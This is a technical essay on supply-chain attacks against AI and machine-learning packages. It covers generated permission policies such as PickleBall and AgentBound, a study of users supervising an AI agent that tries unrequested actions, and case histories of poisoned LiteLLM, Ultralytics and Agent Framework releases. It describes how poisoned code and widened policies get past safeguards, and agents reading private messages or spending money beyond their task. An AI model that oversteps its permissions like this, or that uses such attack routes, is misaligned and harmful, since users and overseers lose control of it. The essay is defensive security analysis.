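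One of their examples is a tool that writes files and also sends usage statistics to another computer, which its description does not mention. Suppose the user is working on confidential code and wants to permit file changes in one folder but no network access. The process works like this:

1. The developer runs the analyser, which finds both the file writing and the network connection.
2. The tool server sends the synopsis to the user's program when they connect.
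3. Before each call, the user's program compares the synopsis with the policy. It refuses this call because of the network connection.

If the developer removes the statistics, the one remaining difficulty is that the analyser can detect that the tool writes files but not where, because the agent chooses the location during use. The developer therefore has to wrap the file-writing code in a small sandbox, which receives the user's limits with every call and blocks writes outside the chosen folder. The analyser checks that the sandbox is present and that the tool's code does not alter the limits.

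Let *E*(*S*) be the effects that the analyser finds in source code *S*, and let *P* be the effects that the user permits. Leaving sandboxes aside, a call goes ahead only if the user permits every effect the analyser found, that is, if *E*(*S*) ⊆ *P*. If an attacker adds an effect to the source, *E*(*S*) grows but *P* stays the same, so the change can only lead to more refusals. PickleBall instead computes the set of permitted calls from the source, so adding to the source can lead to more permissions.

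An attacker can still misuse effects that the user already permits. The synopsis also has to describe the program that the server is running, since a dishonest server could send the synopsis of a clean version and run another. Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which special hardware on the server provides evidence of which program it is running. The user's program can then check that the analyser examined the same code. This would do for a remote tool roughly what a signed record of hashes could do for a PickleBall policy. The researchers describe remote attestation as necessary for the full system, but do not list it among the parts of their prototype.

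They tested the prototype in three situations, each with a harmless version that the system should allow and a harmful one that it should block:

| Protection | Correct decisions, of 6 |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the whole server | 3 |
| Analysis without sandboxes in the tool | 5 |
| Analysis with sandboxes in the tool | 6 |

This is encouraging, but the researchers designed the situations themselves, and six decisions are too few to estimate how often the system would fail. The prototype also works only for tools written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make programs easier to analyse. Adam and colleagues expect a Python version would have to be more cautious and reject more harmless calls. That would be a serious drawback for machine learning, where most libraries use Python.

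The system is also designed more for careless developers than for determined attackers. It does not cover tampering with the server's operating system or a compiled program. And it assumes that a suitable policy exists for every request, which leaves open who will write it.

### How people use their own rules

An experiment from August 2026 gives reason to doubt that the user, the obvious candidate, should write the policy. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI agent through a simulated day. The study took them about 11 minutes on average. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

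The first group approved or denied every action. The second group had a model that let some actions through and sent the rest to them for approval. The third group wrote rules in advance for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
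|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points fewer than the group with the model, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. They answered fewer questions than people who approved each action, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing rules.

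Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions during the simulated day, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a participant's approval and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. None of the requested tasks required private information, so "never" would have been the ideal rule for it, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule.

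This group may have approved so much because people who had written a rule felt they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Four broad categories may have made "ask" seem the only reasonable choice. The money and data were also imaginary, so people may have been less careful than in real life.

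Software developers might do better. Ferreira and colleagues argue that developers can usually tell why a package should or should not need a permission. For instance, a developer would be suspicious if a package that only formats text suddenly requested network access. This is plausible, but their experiments did not involve users. The judgement is also harder for a large machine learning library, which normally accesses files and the network.

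Even a firm rule is useful only if the program enforcing it can identify the tools it covers. Yan built a separate program in which a language model categorized tools by their names, descriptions and expected inputs. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. When the model classified ten difficult tools more than once, it assigned inconsistent types of action to five of them. Those tests used ordinary descriptions, but a malicious developer could write a description meant to make a forbidden tool look harmless.

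## What a poisoned policy gives an attacker who already controls the library

The best argument for trusting the library's source is that an attacker who controls the library can already run code on the victim's computer, and so doesn't need a wider policy. Security engineers often reason this way. In *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, Raymond (2026) describes a report that an attacker could turn off two Windows security features by editing the system's settings. Raymond rejected the report because only administrators can edit those settings, whose purpose is to let administrators set security policy. He compared the report to a complaint that a door lock is insecure because people can open the door from inside.

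In Raymond's example, anyone who can change the policy already controls the computer where it applies. That isn't always true of a policy derived from source code in a repository, because people may compute and enforce the policy on other computers, where someone who can edit the source may have no rights.

The added policy entries help the attacker only if they would let a model file do something on the computer where the policy applies that the attacker's code can't already do there.

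### Code that runs before the loader

Most victims of a poisoned release would install it and import it into the program that loads their models. In that program, the library's code has the same rights as any function that a model file calls. *G* then adds nothing to *R*, and the argument largely holds.

The attacker's code also runs first. PickleBall's loader does nothing until the program loads a model. Code in a package can have several earlier opportunities:

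- **Installation.** In February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish a version of Cline CLI, an AI coding assistant, on npm. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that the attacker had added an installation script that also installed OpenClaw, an AI agent. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times in eight hours. OpenClaw is not malicious, but a similar script could have installed something that was.
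- **Interpreter start.** A package can include a `.pth` file, whose main purpose is to tell Python where to look for modules. Python also executes any line in it that begins with `import`. Python 3.15 introduced `.start` files, which name functions to call at start-up, and Python 3.18 will ignore the older `import` lines. According to Python's *site*, both kinds of code normally run every time Python starts, even if no program uses the package. A poisoned release of LiteLLM took advantage of start-up code in 2026.
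- **Import.** Python runs a module's top-level statements when a program first imports it.

Ladisa and colleagues point out that running code at installation suits attackers because the victim only has to install the package. An attacker who relied on a more permissive policy would also need the victim to generate that policy from the package and then load a particular model file.

However, attackers who already control a computer sometimes edit its access lists. In October 2026, someone published a poisoned version of the Claude Code extension, which adds Anthropic's coding assistant to code editors. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file containing it, then added the attacker's key to the computer's list of keys accepted for remote login, so the attacker could return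 later.

A widened PickleBall policy could also outlast the poisoned release, but it would be a worse way back in than the added key. The attacker could log in with the key at any time if the computer accepted remote logins, but would have to wait for the victim to load the right model to use the policy entry.

The argument is less convincing in other situations:

| Situation | Who runs the altered library? | Whom does the policy restrain? | What does the attacker gain from the policy? |
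|---|---|---|---|
| The user imports a poisoned release with full privileges | The user | The model file | Almost nothing, except perhaps a way to return |
| One computer generates the policy and others use it with a clean library | At most, the computer that generates the policy | Model files on the other computers | Access to computers that never ran the altered code |
| Maintainers ship the policy with the release | Normally, everyone who receives the policy | The model file | Little, unless people use the policy with a clean version |
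| The user analyses source code but never runs it | Nobody | The model file | A way to attack through a model file |
| The altered source contains no harmful action | The user, with no immediate harm | The model file | Harmful actions that the library itself does not perform |
| The policy limits the library or tool | The user, within those limits | The attacker's own code | Wider limits for that code |

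### Policies that travel without the code

Organisations have good reasons to generate a policy once and use it in many places. *GoLeash* (2025), which restricts packages in programs written in Go, works this way. Its users run a program in a trusted environment while the tool records what each package does. They then review the resulting list, and the tool enforces it when the program runs elsewhere.

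Suppose a company does something similar with PickleBall. A build server generates a policy for the toy library from the latest source code, which an attacker has altered. The company then copies this policy to employees' workstations, which still have an older, clean release. The attacker has no code on the workstations, so *R* is empty there. PickleBall's generator reads source code without running it, so the attacker may have no control over the build server either.

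Adding `say_hello` to the policy would not work in this situation. The loader on a workstation would allow the name, but the clean library has no such function. The attacker would need to choose a function that every workstation already has. Python's own `print` can serve as a harmless example:

```python
class GreetingModel(Model):
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("hello",))
```

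The algorithm would then put `print` on both lists. A model file could make any of the workstations print any text the attacker chooses, even though none of them had run the altered library.

The same can happen on a single computer if the user analyses code without running it. For example, the user might generate a policy from a project's newest commit but install the latest official release. The analysis might also include an optional dependency that the user has never installed.

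A widened entry in PickleBall's cache of stored policies could likewise reach people who had only ever installed clean versions of PyTorch.

Kellas and colleagues suggest that maintainers distribute policies with their releases, which is safer in this respect. If the package file contains both the policy and the code, anyone who receives a widened policy normally also receives the poisoned library, which can do more damage by itself. The widened policy matters more if users keep it after returning to a clean version. It also matters more if maintainers publish policies separately from the code, because an attacker might then be able to alter a policy but not the library.

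### Edits that do no harm by themselves

The version of `GreetingModel` that returns `print` is also harmless to people who install it. The class does nothing unless a program creates and saves one of its objects, and even then the result is only a greeting. If the attacker had chosen a more dangerous function, the harm would come from a model file rather than from the library itself. The attacker could publish that file months later or send it to a single victim.

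Attackers can have very different degrees of control over a library. Someone with a stolen upload token can publish any code, including code that steals passwords. An outside contributor has to get each change past the maintainers, who would probably reject password-stealing code but might accept a small class with an unusual `__reduce__` method. For the contributor, a wider policy could substitute for control of the library.

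Research on Java suggests that such edits are feasible. In a saved Java file, an attacker can combine objects from existing libraries so that their methods call one another until one does something dangerous. Security researchers call this a gadget chain. In *Sleeping Giants*, Kreyssig, Riom and colleagues (2025) looked for incomplete chains that small changes to a library could complete.

They tried three kinds of change:

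- They made general classes and interfaces serializable, which allows saved files to contain objects of that type. This also affects every subclass, so a reviewer might approve the change without noticing a dangerous subclass elsewhere.
- They moved fixed values into object attributes marked "final". Java programmers expect these to stay the same, but a saved file can change them.
- They added a class that calls common methods on whatever objects a saved file gives it. Those objects can come from a different library.

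The researchers applied these changes to 533 libraries. Automatic tools reported additional chains in 139 of them, and manual checks confirmed working chains in 53. About half of the 53 needed only one kind of change.

Some of these edits would also look normal, because developers had made an existing class serializable in 190 of 352 actively maintained libraries. PickleBall's rule about subclasses also makes edits harder to review, since a change to a general class can add many others to the policy.

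The study is weaker evidence about what an attacker could get past a reviewer, because the researchers changed every suitable class at once and did not submit the changes to any maintainers. The first kind of edit affected an average of 234 classes per library. The experiment's Java programs also had no equivalent of PickleBall's generated list, so the result supports the general idea that a harmless-looking edit can enable a later attack, but not the particular attack on a policy.

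The attacker also needs victims who use PickleBall. People who load pickle files without restrictions are already vulnerable to a malicious model, so the attacker doesn't need to edit a library to attack them.

### Policies that limit the attacker's own code

The argument fails when the policy was produced from the source code of the library or tool it is meant to restrain. The attacker's code then has only the rights that the policy permits, not all of the user's, so widening the policy enlarges *R* itself.

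*AgentBound* derives the manifest that limits a tool server from that server's own source code. Its threat model, unlike PickleBall's, explicitly includes attackers who control a server. If an attacker can add "read files" to a server's manifest by adding code that reads files, the manifest no longer protects against that code. Asking the developer to check the draft manifest does not help if the developer is the attacker.

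The user's choice of folders and internet addresses still limits the damage. Many attackers would also have little reason to change the manifest, because the server they took over might already have the general permissions needed to steal data. Of the manifests that AgentBound generated for 296 popular servers, 83.1% included outgoing network access and 74.1% included reading files. Adding permissions to the manifest would be more useful to an attacker who took over a server that normally needs very few.

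LavaMoat, a security tool for JavaScript programs, has the same weakness. The developers of MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, created it to limit what each package in a program can access. According to LavaMoat's *Using Policies*, the tool can generate its policy from the packages themselves by recording what each one uses at that moment.

In September 2025, attackers published poisoned versions of several popular npm packages, including chalk, to steal cryptocurrency. In *How to survive supply-chain attacks*, Obici tested the malicious chalk 5.6.1 with a LavaMoat policy generated from the clean version 5.6.0. That policy allowed chalk to read only two properties that identify the user's browser. The malicious code failed when it tried to replace the function that web pages use to send requests.

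Obici warns, however, that generating a new policy while a malicious package is installed can defeat the protection. The attackers would not need to know about LavaMoat. If a developer happened to update the policy while chalk 5.6.1 was installed, the tool could record the access required by the malicious code as access required by chalk.

LavaMoat asks users to review the policy whenever it changes. They can also put their own restrictions in a separate file, which takes precedence over the generated policy. If a user denies a package network access in that file, the restriction remains when the policy is regenerated, whatever the package's source code contains.

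### Attacks on generated policies in practice

There seems to be no public report of an attack that worked by altering a generated policy. The closest known case is probably the attack on XZ Utils, a set of file compression tools for Linux and other systems. An attacker known as Jia Tan became a maintainer of the project and, in 2024, put a backdoor into versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Lasse Collin, the project's original maintainer, confirms in *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024) that Jia Tan created and signed both releases.

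Jia Tan also interfered with a sandbox meant to limit what the compression program could do. When someone built the program, the build system first compiled a short test to check whether the computer supported the sandbox. Jia Tan had put a stray full stop in the test, so it always failed, and the build system normally left the sandbox out without an error. Velvindron (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, drew attention to Collin's repair.

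In this case, an automatic process used the project's source to decide how tightly to restrict the program, although the attack did not target a list of permissions. The attacker, Jia Tan, altered that source in a release that already contained a backdoor. Jia Tan's motive is unknown, but the attacker evidently thought removing a restriction was worth the effort despite already controlling the library.

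The practical effect was probably small. In the same mailing list discussion, sjw (2024) noted that the change affected only version 5.6.1 and only one of the project's two build systems. sjw knew of no Linux distribution that used that build system.

The backdoor itself relied on another kind of harmless-looking edit. Larhzu explains that the malicious files in the public repository did nothing without trigger code that was never in the repository. This is a real case of an attacker splitting an attack so that one part looks harmless, although the parts were not a library and a model file.

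Other attackers have changed settings directly after gaining access to a computer. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a worm called Miasma that added commands to the configuration files of seven tools, including Claude Code and the code editor Cursor, so that opening a project folder or installing its dependencies could run the worm again. Like the login key added in the Claude Code attack, this shows that attackers value control over what a computer will permit or run later, though they did not need a policy generator to get it.

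The lack of known attacks on generated policies is some evidence that attackers currently have easier options, but only weak evidence that such attacks would fail. PickleBall and AgentBound are recent research systems, so an attacker would have few users to target. LavaMoat has been used in practice for longer, but most npm attacks aim for as many victims as possible, and most potential victims do not use LavaMoat.

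Such an attack could also be hard to recognise. After a poisoned release is discovered, investigators normally look for stolen passwords and malicious files, and may not check whether anyone generated a policy while the release was available. Replacing the library with a clean version would leave any such policy in place, so users would also need to discard it and generate a new one from the clean source.

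## Which checks would have caught the known compromises of AI packages

Attackers have put malicious code in several widely used AI packages since late 2024, and investigators have worked out how most of the attacks happened. In most cases, the code was in the package file that users installed but not in the public repository, so comparing the two would have exposed it. Requiring an attestation would have helped less often, because some attackers published through the project's own release workflow.

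### Ultralytics, December 2024

Between 4 and 7 December 2024, an attacker published four malicious versions of Ultralytics on PyPI. Ultralytics is one of the 16 libraries in PickleBall's tests.

The attacker began with a repository that holds Ultralytics' automated workflows. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attacker submitted two draft pull requests and hid a command in the branch name. A workflow ran the command automatically, so no maintainer had to accept the pull requests. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*, the attack then targeted a cache, where one build leaves files for later builds to reuse. Ultralytics' workflow added the malicious code to versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 during the build, while the source code in the repository stayed clean.

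Both versions had valid attestations, which correctly recorded that the usual workflow had published them but could not show that someone had tampered with the build. The attestations did help investigators rule out a stolen upload token and concentrate on the repository and the build.

Ultralytics then released two clean versions, 8.3.43 and 8.3.44, but its workflow still had access to an old PyPI token, perhaps left over from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing. The attacker used this token to upload versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly. Neither version had an attestation or any corresponding activity in the repository. A user who required an attestation from the usual workflow would therefore have accepted 8.3.41 and rejected 8.3.45.

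The attacker also changed where the malicious code was. In 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, it was in the constructor of the `YOLO` class, so creating a `YOLO` object downloaded a cryptocurrency miner and started it with a new function called `safe_run`, a name that fit with the library's existing `safe_download`. In 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, the code was in a file that Python runs as soon as a program imports the library.

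Schulz and colleagues estimate that the poisoned versions were available for more than 12 hours. Version 8.3.45 sent data from infected computers to a public web service, where the researchers could read the records of 196 requests, 94 from GitHub Actions and 91 from Docker containers. The sample is small and comes from the first minutes after the release, but it suggests that many victims were automated systems.

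Some users suspected that a malicious model was also involved, because scanners on Hugging Face had flagged several Ultralytics models. Schulz and colleagues concluded that these were false alarms. The scanners had flagged the models' use of `getattr`, an ordinary way to look up a method of a neural network class. The attacker had altered only the library's Python code.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that the project ran in its automated workflow. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and according to PyPI, this exposed an upload token.

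LiteLLM's maintainers state that its GitHub repository was not compromised and that people who installed the library from it were safe. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the security company Endor Labs also found that the malicious code was not in the repository. In version 1.82.7, the code was in one of the library's existing files and ran when a program imported that file. Version 1.82.8 also had a `.pth` file, which ran the code whenever Python started.

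LiteLLM's maintainers say the poisoned versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, since PyPI carried out the quarantine. Users downloaded them more than 119,000 times.

LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only after this attack, so its earlier, legitimate releases probably had no attestations either. A rule requiring attestations would have blocked the poisoned versions, but it would also have prevented users from installing LiteLLM at all. A milder rule that flagged a release only when its project had stopped providing attestations would have missed the poisoned versions.

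People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because its build used a fixed list of dependency versions and so did not fetch the poisoned packages.

After the attack, the maintainers checked their earlier releases for malicious code. For each of 20 PyPI releases, they published the hash of the package file and the Git commit that its contents matched. The same comparison would have exposed versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 before anyone installed them. Such comparisons therefore seem practical for a large, frequently updated library, at least for people who know how its releases work.

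### LiteLLM, October 2026

IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that after the March attack, the project moved releases to a private repository, adopted Trusted Publishing and signed its Docker images. It also allowed only one account, tied to a particular laptop in the office, to publish releases. An attacker nevertheless published a poisoned version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's own analysis:

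1. On 27 May, a file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service went into a public repository. The team noticed the mistake and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to reach the service and take a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation.
3. With the owner's access to every repository, the attacker obtained similar tokens from two engineers.
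4. Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

The approval step that PyPI recommends did not help here, because the attacker controlled the approver's account.

The attacker also changed the release workflow to use source code from `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the genuine repository, `BerriAI/litellm`, which has no hyphen. According to IT-Administrator, the official source code for version 1.107.0 did not contain the malware. LiteLLM acknowledges that its release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

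TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that the attacker left the application's code alone and added three start-up files to the package. The malware therefore ran whenever Python started. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the release was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000.

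A publish attestation would probably not have exposed the attack. The attacker had taken over the registered workflow, so the attestation would have listed the same publisher as a legitimate release.

Information about the source could have been more useful. Help Net Security reports that build records for the project's Docker image contained the look-alike repository's name. Checking that name carefully could have revealed the attack, although a person could easily overlook a one-hyphen difference. After March, LiteLLM had planned to add SLSA build provenance, which would have exposed the look-alike only if it recorded the repository from which the workflow took the code. Some provenance records instead identify the repository that contains the workflow, which here was LiteLLM's own.

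In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with temporary keys like those Sigstore uses, but a hijacked workflow could still produce a valid signature.

### Microsoft's Agent Framework, November 2026

On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that both versions, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, stole login details whenever Python started. The attacker uploaded 1.26.2 after PyPI had quarantined 1.26.1, so the quarantine had not removed the attacker's access.

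Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* that the two uploads were roughly half an hour apart. PyPI removed both versions in less than an hour, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*.

The poisoned package still installed the genuine `agent-framework-core` package, so the framework worked normally. In version 1.26.2, the attacker also restored Microsoft's original file that runs on import and put the start-up instruction in a new file. Someone who checked only the restored file would have found nothing wrong. A comparison of the package with its source therefore has to look for added files as well as changed ones.

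It is not clear how the attacker got in. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reports that investigators suspect someone gained access to an account that could publish the package. 24 Chasa's *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти*, citing The Register, reports unauthorised access to an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation. Both could be true, since an administrator may be able to control the release process.

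It is also unclear whether the malicious code was ever in the repository. Microsoft made the repository private during its investigation, and at the end of November it could not say when the repository would reopen. Closing it may have been a sensible precaution, but it stopped outsiders from comparing the poisoned packages with the source. An organisation that relies on this comparison should keep its own copy of the repository.

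### An attack committed to the repository

In September 2026, an attacker poisoned a smaller npm package, `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`, and put the malicious code in its public repository. The package is a tool server for AI agents, the kind of server that AgentBound restricts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) describes the security company CloudSEK's investigation of the attack.

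The attacker had gained permission to change the repository's main branch, possibly by infecting a developer's computer. They edited three lines of the release workflow so that any change to the main branch would start a release. Fourteen minutes later, they changed the workflow again so that it could publish without anyone's involvement. The first malicious version, 0.2.20, did not install properly, but 0.2.21 worked and remained the newest version for about 36 minutes.

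Version 0.2.21 had a valid attestation that identified the attacker's commit. According to CloudSEK, provenance shows where a package was built, not whether its source can be trusted. The malicious code was a single line in a 99-kilobyte file, and it was in both the repository and the package, so an independent rebuild would have reproduced it.

Checking how the source had changed might have helped. CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever someone changes the conditions that start a release workflow. SLSA's Source Track could also have helped, but only if the project required review and the attacker could not turn that requirement off. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the protection on a branch.

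### The checks compared

The table below assumes that a user runs each check before installing a release:

- **Pinned hash:** the user has a lock file from before the attack and does not update it.
- **Required attestation:** the installer accepts only files with a valid attestation from the project's usual publisher.
- **Comparison with the repository:** the user compares every file in the package with the official source for that version.
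- **Independent rebuild:** a separate service builds the package from the official source and publishes the result.

| Poisoned release | Pinned hash | Required attestation | Comparison with the repository | Independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Would have stopped it | Would not have helped | Would have stopped it | Would have shown it afterwards |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it | Would have shown it afterwards |
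| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it, but probably honest releases too | Would have stopped it | Would have shown it afterwards |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Would have stopped it | Probably would not have helped | Would have stopped it | Would have shown it afterwards, if the service could rebuild the package |
| Agent Framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | Would have stopped it | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
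| dforge-mcp 0.2.21 | Would have stopped it | Would not have helped | Would not have helped | Would not have helped |

Pinned hashes protect users only by keeping them on an old version. A lock file that a developer updated during an attack would contain the poisoned file's hash, so CloudSEK advises users of dforge-mcp to treat any lock file that contains version 0.2.21 as a sign of compromise.

Requiring attestations would clearly have stopped only the releases that attackers uploaded with PyPI tokens. As more projects stop using these tokens, attackers have more reason to take over release workflows. The two attacks on LiteLLM fit this pattern but are too few to establish a trend.

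An attestation check can also fail if it identifies a repository only by name. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes a flaw that Bloom Security found in npm. When a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a repository, its old name could become available. Someone else could then create a repository with that name and publish a new release of the package from it with a valid attestation.

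A user who compared the repository's name with the one in earlier attestations might not have noticed a change, because the names would match. The permanent number that GitHub gives each repository would be different. GitHub, which owns npm, has since changed how Trusted Publishing works. According to npm's documentation, the first successful release now ties the package to the repository's permanent identity. It is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw.

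Comparing the package with its repository would have stopped more of these attacks than requiring attestations, but only if the user chose the right repository. The build record for LiteLLM 1.107.0 led to `Berri-AI/litellm`, which held the attacker's source, so a user who compared the package with that repository might have found a perfect match.

The comparison can also produce false alarms, because a legitimate release workflow may change files before the build, as freezegun's did. A user who checked only a few familiar libraries could find the right commit more easily than an automated tool, but would still have to examine any remaining differences.

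An independent rebuild takes longer than a comparison. PyPI removed the LiteLLM and Agent Framework releases within hours, so a rebuild might have finished only after many people had installed them. A user could wait for a matching rebuild before installing anything, but that would delay every update.

Existing rebuilding tools could in principle have handled the Ultralytics wheels, which were labelled as containing no compiled code for a particular processor. LiteLLM 1.107.0 had seven wheels for macOS, Linux and Windows, which suggests that it did contain compiled code. The tools that Dietrich and White tested cannot handle such wheels, but comparing the file lists could still have revealed the three added start-up files.

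Comparing packages with their repositories may work less well in future than it would have in these cases. If more users did it, attackers would have a stronger reason to put their malicious code in the repository, as the dforge-mcp attacker did.

### What a policy generator would have read

The gap between repository and package file also determines what a policy generator analyses:

| Poisoned release | Generator that reads the repository | Generator that reads the package file |
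|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Clean code | An altered `YOLO` class and a new function that starts a program |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | Clean code, with no matching release | Malicious code that runs on import |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Clean code | Malicious code in an existing file, and in 1.82.8 a start-up file |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Clean code, if it reads the official repository | The usual application code and three added start-up files |
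| Agent Framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | Unclear | A start-up file that steals login details |
| dforge-mcp 0.2.21 | The malicious line | The malicious line |

For Ultralytics, PickleBall would probably have produced the same policy from the compromised source code as from the clean code. Neither the code that Schulz and colleagues found in the `YOLO` constructor nor the code that ran on import added any `__reduce__` methods, subclasses or attributes.

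An unchanged policy would not have protected the user. A program normally opens an Ultralytics model by creating a `YOLO` object. In 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, the malicious code was at the beginning of that object's constructor, so the miner would have started before PickleBall's loader opened the model file. In 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, the malicious code ran earlier, during import.

The Ultralytics compromise supports the argument that an attacker who controls a library does not need a wider PickleBall policy. The attacker could have added entries to the policy but had no reason to, because the victims ran the altered library directly. The argument has less support for people who generate a policy from code they never run.

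LiteLLM and Agent Framework are not libraries for loading pickle models, so a PickleBall user would not normally generate policies for them. They could still undermine PickleBall if a user installed them in the same Python environment for another project. Start-up files like those in LiteLLM 1.107.0 would run before the program imported PickleBall, and similar code could turn off the loader's checks.

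The choice between the repository and the published package as the policy's source matters more when the policy limits what the library itself may do. A policy generated from the poisoned Ultralytics package could have treated running a downloaded program as normal behavior for the library. If the generator had used the clean repository, the policy would have described only the legitimate code, and the system could have enforced it on the poisoned package. This would have had much the same benefit as freezing the policy before the attack.

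However, the limits would have to be specific, because general permission to use the network would have allowed much of what the attackers did. Ultralytics already had a function for downloading files, and LiteLLM has to contact the companies whose language models it calls. A policy that permitted only particular internet addresses could have stopped both LiteLLM attacks from sending out stolen passwords, because the data went to addresses the library did not normally use.

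A generator that analyses only the modules a program imports might miss start-up files, and limits that take effect when the program imports a library would come too late to restrict them. The system would have to restrict the whole Python process from outside, as AgentBound's container does. LiteLLM describes the malware in version 1.107.0 as compiled, and a generator that reads only Python source could not have analysed the compiled code.

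With dforge-mcp, it makes no difference whether AgentBound's language model generates the manifest from the repository or the package. The malicious line started a chain that ended with remote control of the computer. If the model had detected that the server could now run commands and contact the attacker, it might have added those permissions to the manifest. If it had missed the line, the manifest would have stayed narrow and the container might have blocked the attack. A more capable model could therefore have given the attacker more access, unless someone compared the new manifest with the old one and asked why the server now needed to run commands.

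## Whether a poisoned release can be noticed before it is used

The poisoned LiteLLM releases of March 2026 had more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI stopped installers from downloading them by quarantining them. In PyPI's timeline, the first report of malware came after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and the quarantine followed 1 hour and 12 minutes later.

PyPI estimated from the download count that 40 to 50% of installs were unpinned, meaning they fetched the newest version. LiteLLM normally had 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute. The poisoned versions were downloaded about 780 times a minute, which is 46% of the normal rate.

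A related attack on telnyx, another popular Python package, lasted longer. The first report came after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and the quarantine after 3 hours and 42 minutes.

The October attack on LiteLLM was shorter, and some people noticed it almost immediately. The cybersecurity startup Aisle says it caught the release 3 minutes and 14 seconds after publication, according to Lupa.cz's *Zatímco se řešily chyby v PHP, útočníci propašovali malware*. TecnoAndroid reports that several security companies had identified the attack within six minutes. But LiteLLM's maintainers learned of it only shortly before 13:00 UTC, about 80 minutes after the upload, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). The Vanguard USA puts the quarantine at 13:20.

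| Poisoned release | First known warning | Quarantine | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | A report to PyPI after 1 h 19 min | After 2 h 32 min | More than 119,000 |
| Telnyx | A report to PyPI after 1 h 45 min | After 3 h 42 min | Unknown |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | A security company's detection after about 3 min | After 1 h 41 min | About 49,000 |

PyPI's method gives a lower share of unpinned installs for October. The 49,000 downloads in 101 minutes were 21% of normal traffic, based on a figure of about 23 million downloads a week that Help Net Security attributes to the security company Socket. More users may have learned to pin their versions or wait before installing new releases, but the comparison is rough because the download counts come from different sources.

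Even a short exposure can do a lot of damage. Help Net Security reports that the security company Hudson Rock linked data stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains. The Vanguard USA reports that in October, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours.

### Waiting a few days

A cooldown is a rule that makes an installer ignore releases younger than a set number of days. With a three-day cooldown, pip or uv (a faster alternative to pip) would have skipped all the releases in the table and installed an older version, even if the user didn't know about the attack.

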